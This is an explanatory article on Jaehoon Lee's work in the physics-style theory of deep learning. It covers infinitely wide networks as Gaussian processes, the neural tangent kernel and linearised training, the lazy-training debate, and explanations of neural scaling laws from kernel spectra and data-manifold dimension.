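# Jaehoon Lee's influence on the physics-style science of deep learning and scaling

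## What did Lee and his co-authors show about very wide neural networks?

Jaehoon Lee is a machine learning researcher at Anthropic who began as a string theorist. He completed his physics PhD at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2015, then spent two years at the University of British Columbia, where, according to his personal page, he worked in the String Theory Group. He moved into machine learning in 2017 through Google's Brain Residency, a research training programme. He stayed at Google for seven years, working on the science of pretraining towards the end, and joined Anthropic in June 2024. According to his Google Research staff biography, *Jaehoon Lee*, in 2019 he co-organised a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and a winter conference at the Aspen Center for Physics. The Aspen series continued in 2023 and 2026.

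Lee wrote his best-known papers with a group at Google Brain that included Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, Yasaman Bahri, Jeffrey Pennington, Samuel Schoenholz, Lechao Xiao and Roman Novak. Their approach came from physics. In announcing the 2019 ICML workshop *Theoretical Physics for Deep Learning*, Lee and his fellow organisers described physics as the search for "concise, quantitative, and predictive descriptions" of large and complex systems, and proposed trying its tools on neural networks. The group looked for a limit in which a network becomes simple enough to solve exactly, then measured how far real networks depart from that solution. The pressure of a gas follows a simple law, even though nobody can track every molecule, because the individual motions average out. The group looked for a similar effect in networks with a great many units.

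### Networks, kernels and Gaussian processes

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and is made of layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a fixed nonlinear function. Two common choices are ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and tanh, an S-shaped curve. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and the number of units in each is the network's width. In a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, width means the number of channels, roughly the number of different filters per layer.

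Training adjusts the parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. Squared loss, the sum of the squared errors, is the easiest to analyse. Gradient descent computes the slope of the loss with respect to every parameter and moves each parameter a small step downhill. The learning rate sets the size of the step. This process is hard to analyse because the slopes change as the parameters move, and a network may have millions of parameters.

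Kernel methods avoid that difficulty by predicting the answer for a new input directly from its similarity to the training examples, using matrix algebra instead of gradual training. The kernel is the function that scores how similar two inputs are. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the function's values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. Its kernel gives the covariances between those values, so two inputs with a high similarity score tend to get similar values.

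Physicists also look for power laws. If a loss falls in proportion to x^(-a), where x is the amount of data, parameters or computation, then a is the scaling exponent. With a = 0.5, quadrupling x halves the loss. Researchers later used the kernels described below as one way to derive such exponents.

### A random wide network is a Gaussian process

Radford Neal established the starting point in 1994, for networks with one hidden layer. If all the weights and biases are drawn at random, independently and with mean zero, the output is a sum of independent and identically distributed terms, one per hidden unit. If the variance of the weights also shrinks in proportion to one over the width, the sum neither grows without bound nor shrinks to zero as units are added, and the central limit theorem makes it Gaussian. The same argument shows that the outputs for any finite set of inputs are jointly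 Gaussian in the infinite-width limit. This is the definition of a Gaussian process, so the random network is a Gaussian process in that limit.

Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, extended the argument to networks with any number of hidden layers. An author note gives equal credit to Lee and Bahri, who were then both Google residents. The proof goes layer by layer. If the sums entering one layer follow a Gaussian process, independently for each unit, then the units' outputs after the nonlinear function are still independent and identically distributed. The sums entering the next layer are therefore also Gaussian as the width goes to infinity.

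All that remains is to track the kernel. Write w for the weight variance (before the division by width), b for the bias variance and d for the number of input values. The first kernel is a rescaled dot product of the two inputs:

K₀(x, x′) = b + w (x · x′) / d

Each later kernel follows from the one before it:

Kₗ(x, x′) = b + w × the average of φ(u) φ(u′)

Here φ is the nonlinear function, and u and u′ are two Gaussian variables whose variances and covariance come from the previous layer's kernel. For each pair of inputs, only these three numbers pass from layer to layer. The kernel at the last layer is the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel.

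For ReLU the average has a closed form. For two inputs of equal length at right angles, with w = 2 and b = 0, the recursion starts with a correlation of 0 under the first kernel and raises it to 0.32, 0.49 and 0.60 over the next three layers. Random ReLU layers make different inputs more alike, and in a very deep network the kernel barely distinguishes them. Lee and colleagues found that this affected accuracy in practice. Their Gaussian processes were most accurate when w and b were near the boundary where an earlier theory of signal propagation had located the trainable deep networks, and performed poorly far from it.

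Youngmin Cho and Lawrence Saul had already published layered kernels of the same form in 2009, and Tamir Hazan and Tommi Jaakkola had built Gaussian process kernels for two hidden layers in 2015. The 2017 paper identified the general recursion as the covariance of a deep network's Gaussian process and used it to make predictions on real data.

Matthews, Rowland and colleagues reached the same limit at the same time and treated it more rigorously in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2018). The main derivation by Lee's group sends the first layer's width to infinity, then the second's, and so on, whereas all the layers of a real network are finite at once. A finite layer is only approximately Gaussian, and the errors could in principle build up in the layers above. Matthews and colleagues proved convergence with all the layers growing together, for nearly all commonly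 used nonlinear functions. An appendix to the 2017 paper by Lee's group also gives an alternative derivation, for Gaussian weights, that does not depend on the order of the limits. Matthews and colleagues also compared Gaussian processes with small Bayesian networks, which average over all parameter settings weighted by their probability given the data, and found close agreement on five of six datasets.

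Lee's group compared their method with networks trained in the ordinary way, which the Matthews paper did not do. They used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained fully connected networks, in which every unit receives every output of the layer below, using a variant of gradient descent, and tuned the depth, width and learning rate. Both methods treated classification as a squared-loss problem. The test accuracies were as follows.

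| Training images | ReLU network | ReLU Gaussian process | Tanh network | Tanh Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1,000 | 92.52% | 92.79% | 92.54% | 92.66% |
| MNIST, 10,000 | 97.71% | 97.65% | 97.45% | 97.73% |
| MNIST, 50,000 | 98.64% | 98.75% | 98.57% | 98.79% |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 32.25% | 36.08% | 33.78% | 37.02% |
| CIFAR-10, 10,000 | 45.45% | 47.80% | 44.29% | 47.66% |
| CIFAR-10, 45,000 | 53.13% | 55.66% | 50.34% | 55.58% |

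The Gaussian process did better in eleven of the twelve comparisons. On MNIST the margins were too small to mean much (0.11 points is eleven test images), but on CIFAR-10 they ranged from about two points to just over five. Trained networks also came closer to the Gaussian process as they got wider. In a separate run of 180 five-layer networks on CIFAR-10, the widest consistently generalised best. The Gaussian process gives a variance for each prediction, and these variances closely tracked the actual errors when the group averaged over batches of 100 test images.

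This result was surprising because the success of neural networks is usually explained by feature learning, in which a network's internal representations of its inputs change during training. A fixed kernel does no feature learning, yet it performed no worse here. But the comparison covers only fully connected networks, which are a weak choice for images, and 55% on CIFAR-10 is a modest score.

### What gradient descent does to a wide network

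The 2017 theory describes a network before training, or one trained by ideal Bayesian averaging, but practitioners use gradient descent. Lee's group had noticed that the two training methods gave similar accuracy at large width, and wondered whether gradient descent might be doing something like Bayesian inference.

The tool for answering this came from elsewhere. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, asked how a network's outputs move while gradient descent moves its parameters. Suppose a small training step reduces the error on input x′. The step changes each parameter in proportion to the slope of the output at x′ with respect to that parameter. The resulting change in the output at another input x depends on the slopes at x. Multiply the two slopes for each parameter, add up over all the parameters, and the result is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), written Θ(x,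 x′). It measures how much learning about x′ changes the answer at x. For squared loss, with f the vector of outputs on the training set, y the targets and η the learning rate, the outputs follow

df/dt = −η Θ (f − y)

In an ordinary network, this equation is no easier to solve than the original problem, because Θ depends on the parameters and changes with them. Jacot and colleagues proved that in the infinite-width limit, Θ is not random and stays constant throughout training. The equation is then linear, and each independent direction of the error decays exponentially at a rate set by an eigenvalue of Θ (the factor by which the matrix stretches that direction). Their proof took the layer widths to infinity one after another and treated training as a continuous flow, and their experiments were small.

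Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, worked out what this implies for the parameters themselves. Lee and Xiao were equal contributors. Replace the network by its first-order Taylor expansion around the initial parameters θ₀:

f-lin(x) = f₀(x) + (slopes of f₀ at x) · (θ − θ₀)

This linearised network is a straight-line function of its parameters, though still a complicated function of its input. Its slopes never change, so its tangent kernel is constant by construction, and for squared loss one can write down the whole course of training without running it:

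f(t) − y = e^(−ηΘt) (f(0) − y)

A similar formula covers inputs outside the training set. The 2019 paper's central theorem is that a wide enough real network stays close to this linear model for the whole of training. It assumes squared loss, full-batch gradient descent (every step uses all the training data), hidden layers of equal width n, and a limiting kernel whose smallest eigenvalue is above zero. The learning rate must be below a critical value:

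critical rate = 2 / (smallest eigenvalue of Θ + largest eigenvalue of Θ)

Under these conditions, the gap between the network's outputs and those of its linearisation shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of n. Making the network sixteen times wider cuts the bound to a quarter. The same bound applies to the change in Θ during training. Each weight barely moves, but there are so many weights that their small movements add up to a finite change in the output.

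The theorem extends the earlier NTK result to discrete steps, with an explicit limit on their size, and to networks whose layers all grow together. It also gives the rate at which the approximation improves. Lee and colleagues also showed that the effect does not depend on the parameterization, the rule for how initial weights, multipliers and learning rates change with width. Jacot's group had used an unusual parameterization, but networks in the standard one behave the same way if the learning rate falls in proportion to one over the width.

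They could now also answer the Bayesian question, at least in the infinite-width limit. The predictions of infinitely wide networks trained from different random starts form a Gaussian distribution at every moment of training, and the 2019 paper gives its mean and variance as explicit functions of time. Gradient descent reproduces the NNGP's Bayesian answer if it trains only the last layer, but when it trains the other layers too, the resulting distribution is generally not the Bayesian posterior of any probabilistic model.

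### A worked example with two training points

Suppose the tangent kernel for two training examples has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Its eigenvalues are 3, for equal errors on the two examples, and 1, for equal and opposite errors. The critical learning rate is 2/(1 + 3) = 0.5.

When learning rate times time equals 1, the shared part of the error has fallen to e⁻³ (about 5%) of its initial size, and the opposed part to e⁻¹ (about 37%). The network learns what the two examples have in common much faster than how they differ.

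Now let the targets be 1 and 0 and let both outputs start at 0. At the same moment, the outputs are 0.79 and 0.16. The second output has temporarily moved away from its target because the kernel couples the two examples, so fitting the first also raises the second. With more training, the second output returns to 0. For a new input that scores 1.5 with each example, the prediction also starts at 0, reaches 0.48 at this moment and ends at 0.5, halfway between the two targets.

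Each discrete training step multiplies an error component by one minus the product of the learning rate and that component's eigenvalue. At the critical rate of 0.5, the factors are −0.5 and 0.5, so both components halve in size at each step, and the first overshoots zero and changes sign. This linear model diverges only above a rate of 2/3. Staying below the critical rate is therefore a sufficient condition for the theorem, but training can still succeed somewhat above it.

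The eigenvalues of real kernels are far more uneven. For a batch of 512 MNIST digits, Jacot and colleagues measured leading eigenvalues of 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078, so the first component of the error decays about forty times faster than the second. They saw this as a reason to stop training early, since the slower components tend to be the noisy ones.

### How well finite networks matched

Lee and colleagues devoted much of the 2019 paper to testing how wide a finite network must be for the infinite-width theorem to describe it well. In the first experiment, they trained 100 networks from different random starts, each with three hidden layers of 8,192 units, on 128 examples, and examined their outputs for inputs interpolated between two training points. The mean and spread of the outputs across networks followed the predicted curves throughout training. The final distribution was similar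 to the Bayesian NNGP prediction but visibly different from it, as expected from the theory.

This cleanly confirms the theory in conditions that favour it. The network has about 134 million weights between its hidden layers alone, or roughly a million for each training example.

The second experiment was closer to practice. The group trained a wide residual network, a convolutional design with shortcut connections that was popular in computer vision, and its linearised version on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The network had 1,024 channels in every layer and was trained with momentum and batches of eight. The two agreed closely in their outputs on individual images and in their loss and accuracy curves. None of the proofs covered this architecture or this way of training, so the agreement is stronger evidence than the first experiment.

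Other measurements showed where the approximation weakens. The error fell with width but grew with the size of the dataset, so a network wide enough for 128 examples may be too narrow for many more. With cross-entropy loss, the usual choice for classification, the outputs keep growing late in training, and narrower networks drifted well away from their linearisations. A finite network's own kernel, measured at the start of training, predicted how it trained better than the infinite-width kernel did. Most of the discrepancy at finite width came from the random draw of the initial weights, and less from change in the kernel during training.

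In the 2019 paper, Lee and his co-authors suggested that "a surprising number of realistic neural networks" may operate in this regime, but granted that some layers of modern networks may be far outside it. Lénaïc Chizat and co-authors had already objected that such "lazy training" might be too simple to describe realistic networks, and Lee's group offered the residual network experiment as part of its reply.

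### Software for infinite networks

Every architecture has its own kernel, and researchers had to derive each one by hand, which could take an experienced practitioner weeks or months. In *Neural Tangents*, Novak, Xiao and colleagues (2019) released a free Python library that automates this work. Lee was the fourth of the paper's seven authors. The user describes a network using standard building blocks, and the library translates each operation on a layer into the matching operation on the NNGP kernel and the NTK. The same few lines of code define the finite network and its infinite-width counterpart. Where no formula exists, the library estimates the kernel by averaging over many random finite networks.

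Novak and colleagues demonstrated it on a 28-layer wide residual network with infinitely many channels, whose kernel would have been laborious to derive by hand. They then compared three infinite-width architectures on CIFAR-10, and accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training images for all three. With large training sets, the residual network did best, followed by the plain convolutional network and then the fully connected network, so the choice of architecture mattered even without feature learning.

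## Do practical neural networks behave like infinitely wide ones?

In the kernel limit, training barely changes a network's individual weights or the outputs of its hidden units, as Lee and colleagues noted in their 2019 linearisation paper. The network therefore fits its training data by recombining the random features it had at the start. The main objection to the theory is that real networks may succeed because their hidden layers adapt to the data. If so, a limit without feature learning may not explain their success, even though it can be solved exactly.

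### Lazy training and output scale

In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) named this behaviour "lazy training", meaning that a model follows its own linearisation throughout training. They argued that the scale of the model's output causes it, and that width matters only because the usual conventions link that scale to width.

A model is lazy if its loss can fall a long way before its slopes change much. For squared loss, Chizat and colleagues derived a sufficient condition:

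(initial error) × (curvature) / (slope)² is much less than 1

Here the slope is the size of the outputs' first derivative with respect to the parameters, and the curvature is the size of the second derivative. Multiplying the output by a constant α increases both by a factor of α, so the ratio shrinks in proportion to 1/α, as long as the initial output stays close to zero. Almost any model whose output changes smoothly with its parameters becomes lazy if α is large enough.

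Scaling up a model's output can make the model nearly linear in its parameters during training, without making it wider. For example, a model with one parameter, w, could have the output α(w² − 1), with w starting at 1 and a target output of 1. If α = 1, w has to rise to 1.414 to reach the target. The slope changes by 41%, so a straight-line approximation made at the start of training is poor. If α = 100, w only has to rise to 1.005, the slope changes by 0.5%, and the approximation is nearly exact.

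The effect of width depends on the factor that keeps the output from growing as units are added. Chizat and colleagues showed that, for a network with one hidden layer of m units whose summed contributions are multiplied by s, the ratio above is at most of order 1/√m + 1/(ms). With the usual choice of s = 1/√m, both terms vanish as the network widens. With s = 1/m, the second term stays at 1 at any width, and the hidden units can keep changing during training. In one test, networks had to imitate a smaller one with three hidden units on synthetic data with 100 input dimensions. The networks scaled by 1/√m generalised poorly as they widened, while the test error of those scaled by 1/m stayed close to zero.

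Chizat and colleagues then tested VGG-11, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. As they raised α from 1 to ten million, accuracy dropped sharply and then levelled off. They also trained widened versions of VGG-11 and a residual network. The ordinary versions reached 89.7% and 91.0% test accuracy, and the linearised versions 61.7% and 56.7%. The linearised networks did worse than two older linear methods that used fixed features and no trained network, which had scored 82.3% and 84.2%.

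Lazy training probably hurts accuracy less than these gaps suggest. The linearised networks reached only 61.0% and 55.0% on their own training images, although a linear model with so many parameters ought to fit them. Chizat and colleagues attributed this to poor conditioning, meaning that the kernel's eigenvalues are so uneven that some components of the error hardly shrink in any practical training time. They noted that Sanjeev Arora and co-authors had reached 77.4% with a linearised convolutional network designed to avoid the problem. That is still well short of 90%, but the gap is less than half as large.

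In the 2019 linearisation paper, Lee and colleagues replied with their finite-width experiments, including the wide residual network. They found that the effect comes from width and not from a particular parameterisation. This contradicts Chizat and colleagues less than it seems to, because both parameterisations that Lee's group compared use the 1/√width scaling, so the result does not cover the 1/m case. Chizat and colleagues accepted that networks with the standard initialisation do become lazy as all their layers widen, and that deeper networks can hardly avoid that initialisation if their weights start out independent with mean zero.

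They disagreed about whether the networks people actually use are wide enough for this to matter. Chizat and colleagues held that networks that perform well are far from the limit. The residual network experiment is some evidence against their view, but Lee's group had kept learning rates small enough for the continuous-time theory to hold. The experiment showed that a realistic architecture can stay close to its linearisation, but not that it does so when trained in the way that works best.

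### The group's own test

The 2019 paper did not settle what determines whether a finite or an infinite network does better. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) studied this question through a large set of controlled experiments. Lee was the first author, and a note gives equal credit to five of the six co-authors.

They used a fully connected network with three layers of 2,048 units and two versions of an eight-layer convolutional network with 512 channels per layer. The convolutional versions differ only at the end, where one flattens the final grid of features into a list and the other averages each feature over all positions in the image (global average pooling). For each of the three architectures, the group trained a baseline network on CIFAR-10 with squared loss, a small constant learning rate and no regularisation, which is as close as a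 finite network gets to the theory's assumptions. They computed both infinite-width kernels for each architecture, then added common training practices singly and in combination. A single kernel for the pooled network took around 1,200 hours of GPU time.

The test accuracies below are for the standard parameterization. Augmentation means adding shifted and mirrored copies of the training images.

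| Architecture | Baseline network | NTK | NNGP kernel | Best kernel, with preprocessing and augmentation | Network with augmentation, weight decay, large learning rate and early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 47.8% | 58.1% | 58.6% | 62.4% | 67.4% |
| Convolutional, flattened | 56.7% | 66.6% | 66.7% | 73.2% | 83.0% |
| Convolutional, pooled | 80.3% | 77.0% | 78.0% | 84.8% | 86.5% |

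The kernels beat the baseline networks by about ten points for the first two architectures but lost by two or three points for the third, which is the most accurate and the closest to what is used in practice. With the full set of training methods, the finite networks beat the kernels in every case.

Fully connected networks trailed the corresponding kernels by ten points because a trained network retains some randomness from its initial weights, which adds to its error. The kernel prediction already averages over all possible initial weights. When Lee and colleagues averaged the outputs of 64 fully connected networks, accuracy rose to about 58%, level with the kernels. Averaging pooled convolutional networks raised their accuracy to about 84%, widening their lead over the plain kernels. The infinite-width theory therefore described the typical fully connected network well but was less accurate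 for pooled convolutional networks.

Two ordinary training practices broke the correspondence even in wide networks. The first was a learning rate above the critical value from the 2019 theorem. Aitor Lewkowycz and co-authors, including Bahri and Sohl-Dickstein, had argued that a rate moderately above this value moves the network from the sharply curved region where it starts to a flatter one, too far away for the original linearisation to apply. Large rates added one or two points for most networks and about five for the flattened convolutional network in the standard parameterization. The second practice was weight decay, which pulls all the weights towards zero. A lazy network has to stay near its random starting weights, and the equivalent penalty in kernel regression applies to movement away from those weights, not away from zero.

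The practices also interact. In the NTK parameterization, weight decay alone raised the flattened convolutional network's score from 60.7% to 61.3%, while weight decay and early stopping together raised it to 75.9%, nine points above its kernel's score. Lee and colleagues had no theory of these interactions and listed them as an open question.

The flattened network also shows how a convolutional network can lose a useful property in the infinite-width limit. When an object moves across an image, a convolutional network's internal response moves with it. In the limit, this provably has no effect on the output unless the network also pools, though it would be expected to help with shifted images. Lee and colleagues tested finite networks by shifting and cropping the test images. Because it was close to the kernel regime, the wide flattened network lost the main advantage of its design, and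 its accuracy fell as quickly as a fully connected network's. A narrower version with 128 channels and weight decay held up much better.

Although the NNGP kernel corresponds to training only the last layer, it predicted better than the NTK in most of the group's comparisons across three image datasets. Training the earlier layers therefore seems to bring little or no benefit in the lazy regime.

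The people who developed the kernel theory also produced much of the best early evidence of its limits. They still wrote in the same paper that wide networks were the most promising direction for neural network theory.

### How fast error falls with more data

Accuracy at a single dataset size is an unreliable measure. In the 2020 study, a preprocessing step that evens out correlations between pixels raised the pooled NTK's accuracy from 77.0% to 83.2%, less than two percentage points behind a network given the same preprocessing. *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran, 2022) argued for comparing scaling exponents instead, because the ranking of two methods can flip as the dataset grows.

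They trained Myrtle, a small convolutional network, to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m, a large set of CIFAR-like images produced by a generative model. To favour the theory, they used squared loss, the NTK parameterization, and learning rates below the critical value. Under these conditions, the network and its kernels would become identical at infinite width. They then fitted a power law to the classification error as the training set grew. The exponents were 0.307 for the network, 0.213 for the infinite-width NTK, and 0.185 for the finite network's tangent kernel at the start of training.

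Ten times more data cuts the network's error to 10^(−0.307), or about 49%, of its previous value, and the infinite kernel's to about 61%. A hundred times more data cuts them to 24% and 37%. To halve its error, the network needs roughly ten times more data, and the infinite kernel needs about 26 times more.

The gap persisted through most of the changes that Vyas and colleagues tried. A network a quarter as wide had an exponent of 0.276, and one sixteen times wider had 0.279. Cutting the learning rate tenfold gave 0.262, still above the kernel's exponent. With the training set fixed at 4,000 images, widening the network first lowered its error, then raised it towards that of the infinite kernel. One would expect this if networks do approach the infinite-width limit but perform worse there than at some smaller widths. The theorems apply when the width is much larger than the number of training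 examples, and practical networks nearly always fail to meet that condition.

Vyas and colleagues also traced the network's advantage to changes in its tangent kernel during training. When they extracted the kernel from a trained network and fitted it to the same examples, it performed about as well as the network. But a kernel extracted after training on 16,000 or 64,000 images and then frozen had an exponent of only about 0.1. The network's kernel has to keep adapting as data are added, and no fixed kernel they tried matched the network's scaling. Their evidence comes from two-class image tasks, and they claimed only that some datasets behave this way.

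Lee returned to the question by scaling up kernel regression. In *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples* (2023), Adlam, Lee and colleagues spread the computation over many machines and reached five million training images, about a hundred times more than earlier work. The kernel matrix for the largest run took up about 100 terabytes. The experiments used all ten classes of CIFAR-5m and three kernels: fully connected, flattened convolutional and Myrtle.

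The error of all three kernels followed a power law over four to five orders of magnitude in dataset size, after falling more slowly below about a hundred examples. The measured exponent was smallest for the fully connected kernel and largest for Myrtle, and it was larger when the test images resembled the training images more closely. These exponents describe mean squared error on ten classes, so they cannot be compared directly with the exponent of 0.213 that Vyas and colleagues measured for classification error on two classes. The results show that a kernel with no feature learning can keep improving steadily with more data, and that its rate of improvement depends heavily on the architecture it comes from.

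The kernels came closer to real networks in accuracy than the earlier work might suggest. The Myrtle kernel, trained on 1.6 million generated images, scored 89.1% on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set, against 89.0% for a residual network trained on the same images. A tuned version trained on the original CIFAR-10 images, expanded twentyfold by augmentation, reached 91.2%, which Adlam and colleagues reported as the best result for a pure kernel method. A finite Myrtle network with augmentation had reached 96.0%, so the kernel still made more than twice as many errors. Kernels did relatively better on less familiar kinds of data. They beat the best previously reported result on three of six tests in a protein-design benchmark, and they outperformed a comparable finite network on a molecular screening task, though not the best specialised network.

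### A limit that keeps feature learning

Very wide networks may still learn features. Chizat and colleagues' factor of 1/m already pointed to another infinite-width limit, in which the last layer starts out smaller.

Suppose the last hidden layer has 10,000 units and the output has to change by about 1. Under the standard scaling, each unit's contribution is multiplied by 1/√10,000, or 0.01. If all the units change the output in the same direction, each has to change by only about 0.01. Under the smaller scaling, the factor is 1/10,000, so each unit has to change by about 1, which is comparable to its original size. As the width grows, the change per unit goes to zero under the standard scaling but stays about the same under the smaller one. But the smaller scaling also makes the network's output at the start of training shrink to zero, which removes the random function that Lee and Bahri's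 Gaussian process describes.

In 2018, several groups worked out this limit for networks with one hidden layer. Mario Geiger and co-authors, and then Greg Yang and Edward Hu, extended it to any depth. Yang and Hu's version, the maximal update parameterization (muP), sets the initial weights and learning rates of every layer so that features keep changing at any width. They also showed that every scaling rule under which a network trains without diverging leads either to frozen features, as in the NTK limit, or to evolving ones, as in muP.

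This settles part of the dispute between Chizat's group and Lee's, since infinite width alone does not imply laziness, but it does not fully explain practical networks. Vyas and colleagues deliberately kept the NTK scaling, and their networks still learned features because their width was finite. A real network can therefore leave the kernel regime because of its output scale, its finite width or a large learning rate, and all three may well contribute.

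In April 2026, Simon, Kunin and twelve colleagues, including Arthur Jacot, who introduced the NTK, reviewed the whole field in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They argue that a "learning mechanics" is taking shape, a mathematical theory of training that predicts coarse quantities such as the loss. Their evidence includes solvable special cases, informative limits, simple empirical laws, a better understanding of settings such as the learning rate, and behaviour that recurs across architectures and datasets.

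Because hidden representations hardly change in the kernel limit, they write that "the NTK infinite-width limit is not the right one to study", and they recommend muP for most purposes. They still count kernel methods as one of the two main solvable models in the field, along with deep linear networks, which have many layers but no nonlinear functions. With a fixed kernel, one can calculate the expected test error for a given target from the kernel's eigenvalues and the structure of the data. The same calculations reproduce power-law scaling and some other puzzling behaviour of real networks, but they tend to overestimate how much data a real network needs. No general model yet combines this tractability with feature learning.

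Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, defend the linear theory on similar grounds. It clearly answers at least one old question, namely how simple gradient descent can reach almost zero training loss on a problem with no obvious reason to be easy. When there are more parameters than examples, a solution often lies close to the starting point, and in the linear regime gradient descent provably finds one.

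Simon and colleagues also state an assumption behind much of this work, which they call the Discretization Hypothesis. It holds that a practical network is a noisy, finite approximation to an infinite one, and that making the network larger mainly reduces the approximation error. They say the hypothesis is unproven and would be false if finite size had some general benefit that nothing else could provide. The networks that got worse as Vyas and colleagues widened them were approaching the NTK limit, so the hypothesis could still hold for the muP limit, where networks learn features even at infinite width.

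The linear picture may still be useful for fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained language model on a narrower task. Simon and colleagues cite work from 2023 and 2025 as evidence that fine-tuning is nearly linear. This is plausible, since the model already has useful features and may need only small changes to its weights. Such evidence would support linearisation as a method more than the infinite-width theory, because the relevant kernel comes from the gradients of a trained, finite network and reflects what the network learned in pretraining. The frozen kernels of Vyas and colleagues fell behind the network as data accumulated, so the approximation probably works best for short fine-tuning runs on small datasets.

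## Can the theory explain why loss falls as a power law?

The error of both kernels and networks tends to fall as a power law as data are added, though kernels usually improve more slowly. Joel Hestness and co-authors in 2017, and Jared Kaplan and co-authors in 2020, had found that the test loss of networks trained on practical tasks fell as a power of the number of training examples, and of the number of parameters, over several orders of magnitude. The exponents were small, and Kaplan's group measured values below about 0.1 for language models.

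In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), Bahri, Ethan Dyer, Kaplan, Lee and Utkarsh Sharma asked why these laws arise and what sets their exponents. They listed themselves alphabetically, so the order doesn't indicate how much of the work Lee did.

### Four regimes

Let D be the number of training examples and P the number of parameters. Either can limit a network's performance. A small network may lack the capacity to make full use of abundant data, while a large one trained on few examples has too little information to learn from. Bahri and colleagues worked out how the loss changes when either the scarce quantity or the plentiful one increases.

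| What grows | What stays fixed | Kind of scaling | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | A model much smaller than the dataset | Variance-limited | 1 |
| Width | A dataset much smaller than the width | Variance-limited | 1 |
| Data | A model so large that it is effectively infinite | Resolution-limited | Depends on data and model, typically below 1 |
| Parameters | A dataset so large that it is effectively infinite | Resolution-limited | Depends on data and model, typically below 1 |

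In the variance-limited cases, the loss approaches a plateau set by the scarce quantity, and the power law describes only the excess above that plateau. Suppose a small network would reach a loss of 0.30 with unlimited data and reaches 0.34 with 10,000 examples. With an exponent of 1, doubling the data halves the excess, so the loss falls to 0.32 with 20,000 examples and 0.31 with 40,000. After that, more data hardly helps, and lowering the loss much further requires a larger network.

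The exponent of 1 comes from ordinary sampling error. The training loss is an average over D examples, so it differs from the loss over the whole population by a random amount with variance proportional to 1/D. Gradient descent follows the slopes of this slightly wrong loss and ends at slightly wrong parameters. Write δ for the error in the parameters. If the test loss is smooth, one can expand it around the infinite-data solution:

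L(D) = L(∞) + slope × δ + ½ × curvature × δ² + …

A typical δ has size 1/√D, but positive and negative errors cancel when averaged over many possible training sets, so the first-order term is at most of order 1/D. The average of δ² is also of order 1/D, so the excess loss is proportional to 1/D, whatever the dataset or architecture.

The argument for width is almost the same. Lee's group had shown in 2019 that an infinitely wide network makes the same predictions as a linear model. A finite network's predictions scatter around these with a variance proportional to one over the width, and the excess loss shrinks at the same rate. Since the number of parameters in a deep network grows roughly as the square of its width, quadrupling the parameters only halves the excess loss.

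Both arguments assume little more than that an infinite limit exists and that the loss varies smoothly near it. Bahri and colleagues expected the data result to hold for training on small batches, but did not prove it.

### Spacing on a data manifold

Networks used in practice are closer to the resolution-limited case, where exponents vary across datasets. Bahri and colleagues traced these exponents to the geometry of the data.

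A photograph with a million pixels is a point in a million-dimensional space, but natural photographs fill very little of that space. Pictures of one cup on a turntable, taken at every angle and brightness, vary in only two ways, so they form a curved two-dimensional surface. A manifold generalizes such a surface to any number of dimensions. Its intrinsic dimension, d, is the number of independent directions in which one can move along it.

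Suppose D training examples are scattered over a d-dimensional manifold. Halving the typical gap between neighbours takes twice as many points on a line, four times as many on a surface, and 2^d times as many in general. The distance from a new input to the nearest training example therefore shrinks as D^(-1/d). If the network gives the right answer at every training example, and neither the network nor the true function changes faster than some fixed rate, the error at the new input is at most a constant times that distance. The loss therefore falls at least as fast as D^(-1/d).

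This is only a bound, and the loss should usually fall faster. Squared loss is at its minimum of zero at each training example, so it grows as the square of the distance from the example or more slowly, which gives an exponent of at least 2/d. The more common estimate, 4/d, assumes that the network fits the function with linear pieces, as a ReLU network does. A good linear piece matches the slope of the true function as well as its value, so the error grows as the square of the distance and the squared loss as the fourth power. *Precision Machine Learning* generalizes this to polynomial pieces of degree n, for which the error before squaring falls as the number of parameters to the power -(n+1)/d. Linear pieces have n = 1, which gives 4/d after squaring.

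The argument also applies to parameters if a network with P parameters can match the true function at about P points. Sharma and Kaplan had already derived the exponent of 4/d for parameters in *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension* (2022), first circulated in 2020.

With an exponent of 4/d, halving the loss takes 2^(d/4) times as much data, which is 32 times as much for d = 20 and about 1,000 times for d = 40. A variance-limited excess loss halves with only twice the data. Brill (2024) reports in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* that measured exponents are often around 0.1, which would correspond to a dimension of about 40.

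### The same exponent from a kernel

For linear models, including infinitely wide networks in the lazy regime, Bahri and colleagues could calculate the loss directly. The eigenvalues of the kernel measure how strongly the model's features vary along each independent direction, from the strongest to the weakest. Suppose that the i-th eigenvalue is i^(-(1+a)), and that the target depends equally on all the features. With D examples, the model can pin down roughly the D strongest directions. The loss that remains is the sum of the other eigenvalues:

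L(D) ∝ sum of i^(-(1+a)) over i > D ≈ D^(-a) / a

For a = 0.5, the sum is about 0.2 at D = 100 and 0.1 at D = 400. (The 2021 text mistakenly multiplies by a instead of dividing by it, but this doesn't change the exponent.) Counting directions this way is a good approximation when a is large. For the general case, Bahri and colleagues used the replica method, a technique from the physics of disordered materials, and got the same exponent.

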